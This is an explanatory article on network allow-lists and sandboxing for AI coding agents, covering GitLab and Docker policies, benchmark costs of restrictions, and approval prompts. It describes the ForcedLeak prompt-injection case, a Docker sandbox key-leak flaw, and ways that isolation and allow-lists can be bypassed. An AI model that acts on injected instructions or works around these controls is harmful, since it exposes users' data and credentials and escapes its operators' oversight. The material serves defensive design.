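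GitLab combines all of these except the prompt. Its sandbox permits four kinds of destination that customers can't remove: `localhost`, `host.docker.internal`, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agent. Containers use `host.docker.internal` to reach the machine that hosts them, so it's safer to run these jobs on machines with no other services, or at least none that lack a password. Docker, which makes container software, gives its own sandboxes narrower access to the host. In a workshop by Collabnix, a Docker community site, the user has to permit a specific port before the sandbox can reach a model running on the same computer.

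A GitLab customer can also switch on a recommended list of about 170 domains. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could use these domains to exfiltrate data. The list includes `gist.github.com`, where any GitHub user can post text, and a wildcard for Amazon's shared storage. It has eight hosts for Python, including a test registry, whereas the stock report needs two.

In GitLab, administrators and projects can both add to the list, and a setting determines how their entries combine. Flexible mode merges the project's permitted domains with the administrator's. Strict mode ignores the project's permitted domains but still applies the domains it blocks. A project can therefore always tighten its own rules but can loosen them only with the administrator's consent. This is sensible because blocking too much harms only the project that does it.

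The project's rules are in `agent-config.yml`, in the same repository as the code that the agent edits. According to GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, branch protection and merge request approval guard this file. A reviewer therefore has to notice if a large code change also adds a domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a stricter rule. The agent can't modify its configuration files, even with the user's approval, and the user has to edit them by hand.

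A project can also undermine the administrator's requirement that jobs run in the sandbox. GitLab enforces the requirement by looking for the sandbox command in the job, but a project that supplies its own container image controls which program that command runs. GitLab warns that it can't guarantee isolation in that case.

According to Docker, its hosted sandboxes instead permit any destination that either the user's policies or the agent's kit allows, unless a rule explicitly denies it. A kit is a packaged configuration for an agent, often written by a third party, who can therefore add destinations to the allow-list. Docker's *Network policies* describes two presets: Balanced, which permits a selected set of hosts, and Open, the default, which permits every host. While Open is on, the other allow rules have no effect, so the customer in practice has a deny-list.

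An approval may also switch off another check. In a March 2026 version of its documentation, Docker explains that the proxy compared a server's IP address with the blocked ranges only if nobody had explicitly allowed the host. So an administrator who approved a host by name also exempted it from the address check, probably without meaning to.

### When the approved thing changes

Docker uses a proxy like Cloudflare's to keep a developer's API keys outside the sandbox. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, found a flaw that exposed them anyway. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes how, once a developer had approved a kit, an update to it could send the developer's real key to an attacker.

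SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker's software recorded which domains the developer approved but did not check them again on later runs. It checked only whether the developer had approved the AI service, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. As a result, a developer who approved sending an Anthropic key to Anthropic had in effect approved sending it to any domain.

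The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key. PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The new version sends a key only to the destinations that the developer approved for that key. It treats an old approval with no recorded destination as missing, so the developer presumably has to approve the kit again. This is inconvenient, but the software cannot safely infer which destination the developer meant.

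Developers can't rely on Docker's log to tell whether a key was stolen, because it recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that it had added a key to the request. SC Media advises developers to review earlier approvals and replace keys after suspicious activity. Replacing any key used with a third-party kit in an affected version would be safer, since a normal-looking log doesn't rule out a theft.

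Salesforce's expired domain stayed on the allow-list after its ownership lapsed. Salesforce Ben, quoting Noma Security, identifies the domain as `my-salesforce-cms.com`. An attacker could place instructions in Web-to-Lead, a public form through which potential customers contact a company. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, would then act on those instructions when it processed the submission (The Hacker News, 2025).

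Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. HTTPS would not have revealed that the domain had changed owners, because anyone who buys a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

An approval record therefore needs more than a name. For a kit, it should include the permitted destinations, the key for each and the exact version that the developer reviewed. If any of these changes, the software should require approval again. For an outside domain, the record should include the expected owner and the date the registration expires. A scheduled job can compare these details with the public registration record and suspend the entry if the domain has lapsed.

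Old entries also accumulate in lists that nobody has attacked. GitLab's recommended list still has `jcenter.bintray.com`, a Java registry that stopped accepting new packages in 2021. The entry is harmless as long as a trustworthy owner keeps the domain, but few projects still have a reason to contact it.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

Davidovich and colleagues tested their twelve coding agents (each a model plus the software that runs it) on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies. One policy had no restrictions, and another only removed the agent's administrator (root) privileges. The strict policy also imposed the 205-domain list, made most system files read-only and limited privileges further.

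Under the strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by between 16 and 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, and its cost rose by 21 per cent. Three attempts per task are too few to rank agents whose results are close.

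Seven tasks had no possible solution under the strict policy. The table gives the results for the other 82.

| Outcome, % of runs | No restrictions | No root privileges | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The network list appears to have had little effect on success, though the experiment did not test it by itself. Removing root privileges accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The network list, the read-only files and the further privilege limits together account for the other 1.8. The network list alone ruled out only one of the seven impossible tasks.

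The list did little harm partly because it was broad. Agents that couldn't reach one source often found the same thing at another, such as R packages on conda-forge instead of R's own archive. The four-entry list for the stock report has no such substitutes, so the agent is more likely to fail if the list's author forgets a host.

Most of the extra cost came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution stopped working under the strict policy and the researchers had to write another. On those tasks, agents cost 2.6 times as much on average, and their success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, costs rose by 14 per cent and the success rate barely changed. An operator can therefore find many of the likely problems by running a known solution under the restrictions before giving the task to an agent.

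To find out what the money was spent on, the researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strict policy. The policy roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate held steady on one and fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other. Almost all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it.

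The strict policy blocked at least one action in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, and it refused a network request in 500. These 500 runs averaged 10.5 network refusals each, because agents kept trying. The agents had no warning of the policy, and the proxy gave no reason for a refusal. An error message that explains the rule, like the one from the proxy that Zarov and colleagues built, might reduce the repeated attempts, but the experiment did not test this.

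### Asking the user

Many products ask the user to approve an unlisted destination instead of blocking it. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, describes manual approval as the most common way to manage risky actions, but warns that people who receive many requests may start approving them without reading them. OpenAI cited the same risk as a reason for not using a strict list of sites in ChatGPT.

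NVIDIA's guidance nevertheless calls for approval every time an agent tries to make a connection that its isolation rules would forbid. NVIDIA considers a single approval for all later runs inadequate, and the Docker flaw illustrates why. But more prompts make careless approval more likely. To limit them, NVIDIA recommends a narrow allow-list for routine destinations, prompts for the rest, and a company-wide deny-list that users can't override.

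Davidovich and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how many prompts this would involve. If their proxy had asked about each unlisted request, about three quarters of the runs would have produced no prompts. The others would have produced about ten each, which is probably enough to make someone stop reading them. The software could instead let one approval cover repeated requests to the same host with the same method for the rest of the task.

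Approval prompts don't work for jobs that run overnight, when no one is there to answer, or for agents that act very quickly. Docker's *17,600 Actions*, written after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, argues that a person can't review thousands of actions at machine speed. This is hard to dispute, though Docker sells sandboxes and so benefits from the argument.

Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a request well. They know what the task is for but may not know who owns `cdn-supplier.example`, and injected text may have led the agent to describe the request as essential. An administrator has time to look up the owner. However, if administrators take three days to reply, users will look for a way around the list, so a strict default needs a fast process for requesting new entries.

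The software should refuse any unlisted endpoint when a job runs unattended or an agent handles private data. A developer working alongside a coding agent can reasonably answer an occasional approval prompt, as long as the prompt shows the host, the method and any credential the request will carry.

### Lists for one task or one phase

The same benchmark supports using a separate list for each task. Only 36 of the 89 original solutions needed any outside domain, so the other 53 tasks could in principle run with access to nothing except the model. A company-wide list gives every task access to every domain that any task needs. A list for one task can be much shorter, and it expires when the task ends, which mostly solves the problem of old approvals.

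Someone has to write these lists. Software can draft one from the file that records a project's packages, leaving a person to check the result. An agent could also propose its own list before it reads any outside material. If it proposes additions afterwards, injected text may have prompted them, so they need the same scrutiny as any other request.

Access can also change within a task, as it can with Sandlock. In Vercel's sandbox, the operator can let the proxy add credentials during setup, then remove them before untrusted code runs, according to a notice that Host Hunters reposted. A malicious package that arrives during setup has no credentials to use later, and a narrower list may also leave it nowhere to send data.

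Closing the network works badly when an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package. Reopening the network would undo the protection. Instead, a separate program could accept a package name, download the package from the approved registry and place it in the sandbox, without giving the agent a network connection.

### Logging before blocking

An audit mode, which logs requests without blocking them, helps operators who don't yet know what their software contacts. For the stock report, a trial run might show that the agent also sends usage statistics to its vendor, and the company could then decide whether to allow that.

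Audit mode provides no protection while it is on. If a page manipulates the agent into contacting an attacker's host during the trial, that host appears in the log among the legitimate ones, and an administrator who copies the whole log into the allow-list will approve it. The trial should use trusted material and contain no real secrets, and someone should establish why the agent needs each host before adding it.

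The log will also be incomplete. In audit mode an agent gets what it needs from the first site it tries, so the log doesn't include the alternatives it would try after a refusal. Operators therefore need to keep reviewing refusals after they start enforcing the list. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* describes a plan to record blocked attempts so that users can review them and adjust their configuration.

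Raw totals of blocked actions can mislead reviewers. In the benchmark, five tasks produced half of all blocked actions, largely because agents repeated failed requests. Reviewers can better judge which entries are missing by counting the separate tasks in which agents requested each host. A host requested in many tasks may well belong on the list. Hundreds of requests for one host within a single task probably indicate a stuck agent or an injected instruction.
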